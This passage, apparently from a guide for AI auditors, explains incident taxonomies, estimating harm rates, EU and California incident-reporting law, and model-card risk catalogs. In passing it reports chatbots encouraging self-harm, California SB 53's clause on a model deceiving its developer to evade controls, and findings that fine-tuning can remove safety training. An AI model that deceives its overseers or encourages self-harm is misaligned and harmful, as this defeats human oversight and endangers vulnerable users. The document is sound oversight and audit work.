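The seven MIT domains are another way to describe harm, but not all of their categories describe harm alone. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, software has assigned 253 incidents to "lack of capability or robustness". This category describes how a system failed, not the resulting damage, so it could include both a car crash and a faulty court filing.

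Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) is a taxonomy of technical causes. Its labels are more technical than the MIT causal labels. Annotators record the system's purpose (such as recognising faces), the technology it used, and what went wrong (such as training data that did not resemble the cases the system handled in use). They mark each label "known" or "potential" and can attach the passage that supports it. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, consider GMF well suited to short or incomplete reports.

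An annotator might label the bankruptcy motion like this:

| Taxonomy | What it records | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Who suffered what harm, and whether it was tangible | Burden on the court and parties; tangible if the reports document a financial loss |
| MIT domains | Type of hazard or harm | False or misleading information, or lack of capability |
| GMF | Goal, technology and technical failure | Legal drafting; language model (potential); invented legal authority (potential) |
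| MIT causal labels | Entity, intent and timing | AI or human; unintentional; post-deployment |

The entity could be AI or human, because a tool produced the errors and lawyers filed them. The software that assigned AIID's MIT labels classified the entity as AI in 699 incidents and human in 281. Few systems harm the public or attract reporters before they are in use, so 958 of the 988 labelled cases are post-deployment, and timing does little to distinguish incidents.

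The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts several taxonomies because its founders assumed that reasonable people could classify the same incident differently. For example, a regulator might want to find every financial loss, while an engineer might want to find every failure of face recognition. AIID sets a minimum standard of quality and completeness, but contributors remain responsible for their taxonomies, according to its *List of taxonomies*.

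None of the hosted taxonomies covers the whole database. One likely reason is that labelling takes a lot of work, and new incidents keep arriving. For CSET's second version, two annotators classify each incident independently and others then review the results, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. Even the automatic MIT labels on AIID's site cover only about two-thirds of the mid-2026 total. MIT's separate AI Incident Tracker is more complete, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026. Krawczyk and colleagues found that AIID's core fields were filled in for nearly all records, but its optional taxonomy fields were filled in inconsistently. An auditor who filters by one of these labels will therefore miss any relevant incident without a label, and should also search the text.

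### Testing whether people and models agree

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify AIID's reports. Its developers ran a small pilot to see whether models could classify reports as consistently as experts, and published the results in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

The team chose ten incidents, one from each MIT domain and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research relied only on the AIID reports. Each reviewer rated severity for ten types of harm and assigned a risk level under the European Union's AI Act, a set of causal labels, a domain and a subdomain. They then settled their disagreements. The team compared the output of eight language models with the agreed labels, including Sonnet 4, the Anthropic model the tracker was already using.

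Severity and EU risk level are ordered scales, on which confusing levels 1 and 2 is a smaller mistake than confusing 1 and 4. For these the team used quadratic weighted kappa:

*weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

Disagreement is the average squared gap between two reviewers' ratings of the same incident, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Chance disagreement is the average squared gap when each of one reviewer's ratings is paired with each of the other's, regardless of incident. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

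In this invented example, two reviewers rate ten incidents on a four-level scale:

| Incident | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Reviewer B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The two raters agree on seven incidents and are one level apart on three. The observed disagreement is 0.3 and the disagreement expected by chance is 1.7, so kappa is 0.82. With ten incidents, changing a single rating can roughly halve kappa. If B had rated incident 10 as 1 instead of 3, the raters would still agree on seven incidents, but observed disagreement would rise to 1.1 and chance disagreement to 1.9, and kappa would fall to 0.42.

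In the MIT pilot, agreement between the two experts (kappa) was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for EU risk level, which a common scale rates as "fair" and "moderate". Agreement on severity was low for two people with the same instructions and documents. The team suggests that incomplete reports, differences in the reviewers' experience and categories that require judgement contributed to the disagreement.

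Several models matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on severity, domain and cause without any changes to their instructions. EU risk level was much harder to classify, and four of the eight models scored below zero. The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to review the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the experts' labels, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five taxonomies. It was also the most consistent model when classifying the same incident three times, giving the same answer 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

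This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the team revised the prompt using the same ten incidents on which it then scored the result, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. For domain, subdomain and EU risk level, each incident changes exact agreement by ten percentage points, and the team treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. Severity has 100 ratings, but they come from only ten incidents. The comparison may also favor the models, because the human score measures agreement between two experts, while the models' scores measure agreement with labels that both experts had discussed and probably improved. A model could therefore beat the human score without being as good as either expert.

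The pilot is good evidence that the original EU instructions confused the models. It also gives reason to distrust small differences in severity scores, whoever assigns them. It can't establish which of the better models is best. The team plans a larger study and will set aside some of the incidents to check the tracker's later performance.

Simpler questions may be easier for both people and models. Mengesha and colleagues asked whether incidents matched a precise description, such as an injury involving an autonomous vehicle. For vehicle injuries, the average kappa was 0.56 between people and 0.69 between people and a model. For harmful chatbot conversations, it was 0.68 and 0.81. These numbers are not directly comparable with MIT's, because only three people rated the vehicle cases and four the chatbot cases, and the study used unweighted kappa. Still, it seems reasonable for an auditor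 to use software to find candidate cases, but not to rely on its severity scores to choose which of them to read.

### What an auditor can learn from a case

For an auditor checking a legal drafting tool, the repository's heading "false or misleading information" is a reason to test whether the tool invents citations. The details of the bankruptcy case suggest what else to check. The errors got past the people who should have caught them, so the auditor should test the firm's review process as well as the tool. The filing was an emergency motion, which suggests testing both under time pressure. The harmed parties include a court and litigants who may never have used the tool, so a survey of its users could miss them.

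Cases are also useful when analyzed together. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) uses AIAAIC's privacy and ethics cases to build a taxonomy of incident types and the circumstances that contribute to them at each stage of a system's life. An auditor could ask a developer or employer about these circumstances in interviews.

Case reports usually lack technical detail. Turri and Dzombak compared AIID, AIAAIC and a third database in 2022 and found that their fields mostly covered visible features such as sector and location. They wanted the databases to record training data, system inputs and outputs, and each change to the data or retraining of the model. AIID has since gained better tags for systems, but its editors can still enter only what the sources disclose. Even a product name may not be enough to identify the system, because Atherton and McGregor warn that a system in a 2022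 incident may be technically different from one with the same name in 2026.

Without logs, the cause of an incident often remains a guess. The MIT tracker lists possible causes for each incident, but a language model infers them from the AIID reports. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, argues that causes are difficult to work out from a system's observable behaviour. Turri proposes a mandatory federal repository of validated first-hand reports that officials could investigate, and an anonymous channel through which engineers could describe failures in detail.

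At least three causes could explain a report of AI-generated errors in the bankruptcy motion. The model may have invented a case, a search tool may have given it the wrong document, or a lawyer may have pasted in an incorrect summary for it to polish. The auditor would test the model for the first, test the search tool for the second and review the firm's working practices for the third. To find out which applied, they would need the prompts, the retrieved documents and the model version from the day the lawyers wrote the motion.

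## What incident counts can and cannot show about how common a harm is

The AI Incident Database almost doubled in size between 2024 and mid-2026, but the count alone doesn't show that AI became twice as harmful. People may have reported a larger share of the harm that occurred, used AI more, or suffered more harm each time they used it, and any mixture of these could produce the same rise.

### Three quantities in one count

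The quantities multiply together:

*reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm reported*

Mengesha and colleagues call the amount of use "exposure", meaning the opportunity for harm to occur. Suppose that law firms draft court filings with AI, and that some filings contain a harmful error. These figures are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI (exposure) | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | Triples |
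| Filings with a harmful error | 1,000 | 2,000 | Doubles |
| Harmful errors per 1,000 filings | 1 | 0.67 | Falls by a third |
| Share of errors reported | 10% | 20% | Doubles |
| Incidents in the database | 100 | 400 | Quadruples |

Suppose the number of court filings with errors from a drafting tool doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, while the number of filings prepared with the tool triples. The share of filings with errors falls to two-thirds of its old level. But the incident database shows four times as many incidents, 400 instead of 100, because reporters now cover a fifth of the bad filings instead of a tenth. A court that has to deal with the bad filings is right to worry that there are now 2,000 of them. An auditor who wants to know whether the tool has become safer needs the error rate, which can't be calculated from the incident counts.

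The total also depends on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count a recurring failure, or harm to people from one model in many separate deployments, as one incident or many.

### Asking a question narrow enough to answer

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they track a disease that doctors under-report in a population of unknown size. Mengesha and colleagues adapt their methods to compare AI harm between two periods. The analyst starts with a "monitoring question" that has four parts, abbreviated to SORT:

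- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm that the analyst will count
- **Timeframe:** the period of observation

The main case study covers conversations between US users and chatbots (subject) in which the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm (opportunity). It concerns how many of these conversations per calendar year (timeframe) involve the chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it (risk event).

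A high ratio of partial to full matches is a sign that the analyst should widen the question. For example, a search for cases in which a chatbot helped a teenager die by suicide would find few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or people who survived.

Next, the analyst estimates total harm and total exposure for both periods, from the best evidence available:

| Tier | Method | Example |
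|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Census data plus a survey of scam calls |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Specialists bound a harm that nobody has measured |
| 4 | Abstain | The experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The result is only as certain as the least certain estimate used to reach it. Incident databases mostly provide a minimum, on the reasoning that actual harm can't be lower than recorded harm.

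Comparing the two trends then gives one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per use rises | Harm per use falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Escalating: respond urgently | Mitigating: safeguards may be working, so keep watching |
| **Exposure falls** | Concentrating: protect the smaller group still at risk | Receding: continue the present approach |

These labels indicate direction but not the size of a harm. A harm can be "mitigating" while its total grows, as with the court filings, and a "receding" harm can still be very large.

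If either trend is too uncertain, the analyst calls the question unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues reached that result for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches, the count for such firms fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while the count for the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to noise and to changes in who supplied Verizon with data, so it doesn't show that the danger to large firms had halved. They also had no usable figure for exposure, since attackers don't announce their failed attempts.

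### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

For the chatbot question, Mengesha and colleagues first looked for a minimum number of harms. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and estimate how many harms each matching entry described. The search found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. The estimated total was two harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

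Two composite entries account for almost all of that jump. One is about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. The other comes from an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That figure covers people who raised the subject, whatever the chatbot replied, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm. The 10,014 is therefore not a safe minimum. After the team removed duplicates and composite stories, the OECD's monitor showed one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. The team's software is also meant to give no result when either period has fewer than three full matches, so the two entries for 2024 are too few to establish a trend.

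No authoritative source had the totals, so they built Tier 2 estimates:

1. From ChatGPT's user numbers, its US share and its share of web traffic, they estimated weekly US users of all chatbots. This rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to every chatbot.
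3. OpenAI had also published how often successive models gave undesired replies in such conversations. From this they assumed a rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
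| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | Falls by 44% |

They classify the trajectory as mitigating, with medium confidence. To test this, they assumed that each harm estimate could be out by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and drew random values within those margins. The trajectory was mitigating in 58.6% of draws, unclassifiable in 31.6% and escalating in 9.8%. The margins are rough judgements, so the decimals mean little, and the exercise supports little more than the conclusion that harm per conversation is probably falling.

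Even that trend depends heavily on OpenAI's figures. The assumed rate of harmful replies doesn't change until August 2025, so the whole improvement comes from what the company reported for its own newer models. OpenAI measured those rates on "challenging" conversations, which suggests that a 60% rate is too high for ordinary ones, as are the totals in millions. The trend could still hold if the bias stayed the same. Applying ChatGPT's figures to users of all chatbots is harder to defend, because its share of users fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years. Character.AI and similar platforms are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile suicide cases, and their designers make the characters agree with users.

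Annual totals can also hide a turning point. Under Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). Weekly harm would have risen and then fallen back to roughly where it started, while the yearly totals show only an increase. The researchers acknowledge that their method misses such reversals within a period.

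Their case study on self-driving vehicles shows how much it helps to have better data. US regulators require companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies reported 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, including some duplicates. Distance driven, which the team still had to estimate, rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles. The estimated crash rate therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and 91% of the draws came out as mitigating. This doesn't show that the vehicles are safer than human drivers, because that would require a comparison with the crashes they prevent.

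An auditor inside a company can often estimate how common a harm is better than either case study could. For example, an employer knows how many applicants its hiring tool scored last year, and how many of them complained or had a decision reversed. The auditor should ask for those totals before looking at any public count. The team estimates that answering one monitoring question takes an hour or two, so the work would fit into most audits.

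### Harms that news-based records miss

Before a harm appears in a public database, somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell someone who will report it. The report then has to be picked up and judged to be within the database's scope. Mengesha and colleagues describe these six steps as a funnel in which the biases multiply. If half of the remaining cases passed each step, only one in 64 would appear in the database.

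Incident databases are most likely to record cases that are sudden, dramatic and obviously involve AI, with an English-speaking victim who can attract attention. A fatal self-driving crash is typical. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern.

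*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found direct evidence, in data from May 2024, that incident databases draw on a narrow set of sources. Four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents. The sites that supplied the most reports were American and British news outlets and an international agency that publishes in English. In the AIAAIC Repository, 46.9% of incidents were from the United States, 5.9% from China and 2.3% from India. Some of that gap must reflect greater American exposure to AI, because American companies build and sell so much of it. But it is hard to believe that India, with about four times as many people as the United States, really has one-twentieth as many incidents.

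Incident counts are harder to interpret for slow harms. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, of which 567 were attributed to malicious actors and only 24 to socioeconomic and environmental harms. Such harms may be rare. But the tracker draws on the AI Incident Database, which accepts only specific events, and a gradual loss of jobs or rise in emissions doesn't happen on a particular date. We would therefore expect a low count even if these harms were common.

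A stronger test compares a database with an independent estimate. For 2025, the AI Incident Database had six individual cases that matched the chatbot question, compared with an estimated 4 million harmful conversations. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would have only about one case in 7,000. Presumably most of those conversations led to no visible injury, so no reporter heard of them. For harms this private or widespread, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data instead of incident reports.

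How much an auditor can infer from finding no reports therefore depends on the harm. A lack of reports is fairly good evidence that a particular self-driving car has had no fatal crash in the United States, but almost no evidence that nobody in rural India has received a biased credit score.

### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty to report would make the records less dependent on journalists. The main ones are Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced "frontier" models that took effect in January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues set out their definitions and deadlines:

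| | AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | Developers of frontier models |
| What triggers a report | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or from loss of control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test, and so materially raises catastrophic risk |
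| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives it | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses California's definition. An earlier version would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

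A hiring tool that unlawfully rejected women could trigger a report in Europe, as a breach of fundamental rights, but not in California. A single suicide after conversations with a chatbot would probably not meet California's definition, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act would cover it only if the chatbot counted as high-risk. Another article of the Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

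The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of reporting under Article 73. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone Article 73, and the law-firm note *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that any provision without a new date still began to apply on 2 August 2026.

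The reporting duty is in force, but the rules that identify the systems it covers are not, so providers probably have little to report before December 2027. Even after that, the Act will apply to most high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. An employer that bought a hiring tool in 2026 and never updated it could still be using it in 2030, and no one would have to report its failures.

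The amendment also changed who receives some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will receive reports about the systems it supervises, including many whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It must pass the information to the relevant national authority. Preparations elsewhere are behind schedule. After the amendment appeared, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that the Commission had not yet published its final guidance on Article 73 and that only five countries had fully notified it of a national contact point.

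Auditors are unlikely to see many of these reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Act does not require anyone to combine the reports or make them public. California exempts its reports from public records requests, and LAist adds that even the copies for legislators and the governor may omit whatever companies call trade secrets. The state will publish an annual summary instead, but Johnson (2025) reports that it will not name the models involved. California's official tracking page, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027 and none as filed.

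An anonymous yearly total would not help much with an audit of a named model, and nobody could turn it into a rate without a measure of exposure. The auditor's best option is to ask the company for copies of every report it has filed. If it has filed none, that would be weak evidence of safety, since a company can report only what it notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

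### Serious harm only, or near misses too

Article 73 covers harm that has occurred. If an AI system nearly shut down a power grid but an engineer stopped it in time, the provider would probably have nothing to report. SB 53 also mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred, but its clause on deception requires a developer to report a model that evades its controls even if no one has been hurt.

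Supporters of wider reporting can point to other industries. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk sectors routinely track near misses to monitor safety, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A power grid engineer who catches a near miss has learned something other operators need to know, and it makes no sense to wait for a blackout before telling them.

The case for a narrower duty is mainly practical. There is no agreed threshold for a near miss, and a company that faces fines needs to know what it must report. In California those fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. Large numbers of alerts also take up the time of the staff who check them. Wider reporting could make careful companies look bad, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more near misses.

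Whether serious harms or near misses are more useful to report depends on what the reports are for. Serious harms are the better basis for measuring a trend. Mengesha and colleagues' comparison between periods works best when reporting biases stay stable, and the share of deaths that companies report should change less than the share of near misses, which could jump whenever a developer installs a better monitor. Near misses are more useful for deciding what to test, because they are probably more numerous and reveal a fault earlier. Regulators can serve both purposes by collecting both and labelling them separately, as the OECD's monitor does with incidents and hazards. California's definition puts deaths and deceptive models in the same class, so a summary with only one total would be a poor guide to either.

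## Model cards and the AI Model Risk Catalog: evidence from developers' own statements

Developers often know about a model's faults before those faults harm anyone, and the usual place to record them is the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the format in 2019. They wanted developers to report ethical issues in a standard way, according to *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for drafting risk reports. A full card covers how the model works, how the developer trained and tested it, its intended uses, the uses to avoid, and its risks and limitations. On Hugging Face, the card is a text file that appears on the model's page. The sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional there, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

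Frontier companies publish much longer documents with their releases, often called "system cards". Brundage and colleagues point out that many "system cards" discuss the model alone, while many "model cards" discuss safeguards around the model. An auditor should therefore check whether the developer tested the model alone or with its safeguards.

### From 461,181 cards to 2,863 entries

Rao and colleagues built the AI Model Risk Catalog from the cards on Hugging Face in July 2024:

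| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Model repositories on the site | 765,973 |
| Repositories with a model card | 461,181 |
| Cards with a section on risks | 64,116 |
| Cards left after removing copies of the same risk text | 2,672 |
| Different risks after software removed duplicates | 3,588 |
| Catalog entries after people removed more duplicates | 2,863 |

The AI Model Risk Catalog draws on the risk sections of model cards, identified by searching for terms such as "limitations", "bias" and "misuse". Where several cards had identical risk text, it keeps only the most downloaded one. Searching the catalog by model name can therefore mislead, because a model can be missing even though its developer published the same warning as a listed model.

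GPT-4o then extracted the risks from the model cards. The prompt defined risk in the OECD's terms and required each entry to have a verb, an object and, if necessary, an explanation, in 20 words or fewer. One example in the prompt is "Underperforms on non-English languages". The prompt also ruled out starting an entry with "potentially", so an entry can sound more certain than its source. If a developer wrote that a hiring model "may potentially rank women lower", the entry would probably read "Ranks women lower". An auditor should read the original card before quoting an entry as a developer's admission.

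Software compared the extracted risks in pairs and treated two as duplicates only if they were similar in both spelling and meaning. It could therefore miss pairs such as "underperforms on non-English text" and "works badly in other languages", which are similar in meaning but not in spelling. This may be why so many repeats survived. The catalog's first author read through each subcategory and removed them, and the second author checked the deletions. This cut the list by another 20%.

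Before that manual pass, GPT-4o had sorted every risk into the DeepMind and MIT categories three times, and the team kept a category for a risk only if GPT-4o chose it at least twice. Repeating the classification reduces the effect of random variation, but it doesn't remove mistakes that the model makes every time.

Rao and colleagues also report 37,401 risk mentions, a count that includes duplicates and so reflects how often developers repeat warnings. The figure of 2,863 is closer to the number of different warnings.

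### What the human checks tested

| Sample | Agreement | Question tested |
|---|---|---|
| 50 model cards | 90% | Did GPT-4o extract the same risks as a person? |
| 50 extracted risks | 84% | Did GPT-4o choose the same category as a person? |
| The MIT repository | 83% | Did GPT-4o sort researchers' risks as the MIT coders had? |

With samples of 50, the first two figures could easily be off by eight to ten percentage points. Rao and colleagues also revised their prompts until the output matched human labels on test samples, so agreement on new cards might be a little lower.

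The third check used far more entries, but researchers wrote them, often at greater length than developers do. Many of the disagreements arose because the MIT domains overlap, so they were not necessarily mistakes.

Finally, the team reviewed the category of every risk in the catalog and judged fewer than 1% to be wrong. This is compatible with the 84% agreement because a reviewer who already sees a label only has to decide whether it is acceptable, whereas a person labelling from scratch has to arrive at the same one. For an auditor, the 84% figure is the safer guide to how reliably a category search will find an entry.

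No one checked how many warnings the search for risk sections missed. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in a set of mostly Hugging Face cards, including 97 for usage information. The search could easily have missed a fault that a developer described under "Tips".

More importantly, nobody tested the models. If a developer warned of a fault that its model doesn't have, GPT-4o could still extract and classify the warning correctly.

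### Blank templates, vague warnings and precise ones

About 85% of the 64,116 risk sections had no real content. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left Hugging Face's default template unfilled. Most of the other sections without real content referred the reader to another card.

These blank templates, rather than developers copying one another's warnings, must account for most of the duplication in the catalog's best-known statistic, that 96% of risk sections are exact copies. Only 9,668 cards had substantive risk text. If all 2,672 unique texts are among them, roughly 70% of the substantive sections are copies. That is still a lot of copying, but the larger problem is that most developers wrote nothing in the risk section.

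The entries that do have content vary greatly. Compare these two, which Rao and colleagues quote:

- "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models"
- "biases toward anime female characters"

An auditor can do nothing with the first entry, but can test the second by asking the image model for "a person" a few hundred times and counting how many anime women it draws. Other precise entries name a dialect, a type of input such as images with "jpeg artifacts" (the blocky marks that compression leaves), or a label that a classifier gets wrong, such as the emotion "fear". Some entries are instructions, for instance that a model "should not be used as a substitute for professional legal advice". An auditor can use these to check whether an employer or a law firm has ignored the developer's advice, but they don't explain how the model fails.

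Discrimination and toxicity make up 44% of the catalog's risks. Another 37% concern safety, failures and limitations, and nearly all of these involve a lack of capability or robustness. Overreliance and loss of human agency account for under 2%, as do socioeconomic and environmental harms. These proportions are partly explained by the fact that 62% of the models are language models. Only 9% of the risks involve an input other than text, so the catalog would help more in auditing a résumé screener than a tool that scores video interviews.

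### The change from 2022 to 2024

Rao and colleagues repeated the exercise on an older set of cards from October 2022.

| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | 32,111 | 461,181 |
| Cards with a risk section | 17% | 14% |
| Cards with substantive risk text | 13% to 16% | 2% |
| Cards with unique risk text | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Average length of a unique risk section | 883 characters | 760 characters |

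The third row is calculated from their counts. It gives a range for 2022 because they report two different totals for that year's risk sections. They emphasise the fall from 17% to 14%, but the share of cards with substantive risk text fell far more steeply. The number of unique risk texts rose from 322 to 2,672, but the number of cards grew even faster, and most of the new cards had no warnings.

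The mix of subjects also changed, with misinformation's share falling to about a third of its earlier level. The share for malicious use quadrupled to 4%, and the share for privacy and security rose sixfold to 3%. Rao and colleagues think these increases come from the growth of models that handle images and sound.

The AI Model Risk Catalog suggests that the share of cards with risk sections may have fallen because many newer models are fine-tuned versions of older ones. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Developers who fine-tune a model may reuse the risk section of the original (base) model. This would explain why so few of the texts are unique, but it doesn't explain the missing sections, because a card with a copied risk section still has one.

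Automatic card-writing seems to explain the blank sections better than copying does. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that a base model's card is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. The lengths would be similar if developers mostly copied the base model's card. About 30% of the derived models' cards contain the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Both findings suggest that many developers let their training software produce a card and never filled in the rest.

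### When a base model's risk carries over

An auditor who finds a blank card can look up the base model's card instead, but may have to go back through several earlier models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that 42.8% of the base models were fine-tuned from others. The longest chain had 40 steps, although most models were at most two steps from the original model. Some ancestry never appears in any card. Chae and colleagues note that developers often train a model on another model's answers and rarely disclose this in a standard way.

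Research on bias suggests that a warning about a base model often still applies after fine-tuning. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that a bias can survive fine-tuning even if the new data doesn't contain it. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found inherited bias, but they could correct it with fairly small changes to the new data, often with little loss of performance. Neutral data may therefore leave a bias in place, so a developer who wants to remove it has to choose data that counteracts it.

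*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared language models that had different data for pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. It swapped the models' fine-tuning datasets and found that each model largely kept the cognitive biases from its own pretraining.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, offer a way to tell which biases are likely to be inherited. They asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They put each question 30 times in the same words, then once in each of 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They calculate the depth of a bias like this:

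*depth = share of direct answers with the favourite × share of reframed answers with the same favourite*

Vo and colleagues call a bias deep if the favourite appears in more than 65% of direct answers and the depth is above 0.40, and shallow if it meets only the first condition. A fine-tuned version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, chose the monarch butterfly in 100% of direct answers and 93% of reframed ones. This gives a depth of 0.93, so the bias is deep. When asked for a random number, the model chose 42 in 73% of direct answers but 13% of reframed ones. The depth is 0.09, so this bias is shallow.

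Olmo's developer has published the model at each stage of training, which let researchers see when the biases arose. Between the end of pretraining and the end of training, deep biases rose from 9.8% to 12.6% of questions, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Among the fine-tuned model's deepest biases, 62% matched the pretrained model's top answer, compared with 21% of its shallowest.

These training results come from a single small model and concern a harmless preference for monarch butterflies, so discrimination may not behave the same way. Still, the method would take little effort to try in an audit. If a hiring model favors men however the auditor words the request, the preference is more likely to come from the base model, and other tools built on that model should be tested the same way.

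Many companies only write instructions for a general-purpose model, without fine-tuning it. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), from researchers at Apple, found that the bias of the original models correlated strongly with their bias under such instructions. The correlation was at least 0.94 for gender when models worked out whom a pronoun referred to, and at least 0.69 for religion when they answered questions, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This means that the models that were more biased originally tended to remain so, though the amount of bias may have changed. Instructions meant to reduce bias did not work consistently.

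Safeguards are less likely than biases to survive fine-tuning. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless, and that most well-meaning developers probably don't realise this. In their experiments, trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup also produced surprisingly different safety scores, so one good score is weak evidence that the new model is safe.

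A copied card can therefore be right about some things and wrong about others. Suppose that a vendor fine-tunes an open model on résumés and copies these three invented statements from its card:

| Copied statement | What the auditor can assume about the hiring model |
|---|---|
| "May reproduce gender stereotypes" | Probably still true, unless the vendor chose data to counteract it |
| "Refuses to rank people by ethnicity" | Nothing, until someone repeats the test on the new model |
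| "Ignores text after the first 4,000 tokens" | Probably still true, unless the vendor changed that limit |

### Model documentation in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies differ widely on how well developers document their models, mostly because they examined different models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an extraction tool on nearly every kind of Hugging Face model with more than 100 downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined a small sample of popular model cards, and Chae and colleagues searched the 500 most downloaded models for safety terms.

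| Study | Models | Share of models |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | All 461,181 with cards, July 2024 | 14% have a risk section, 2% with substance |
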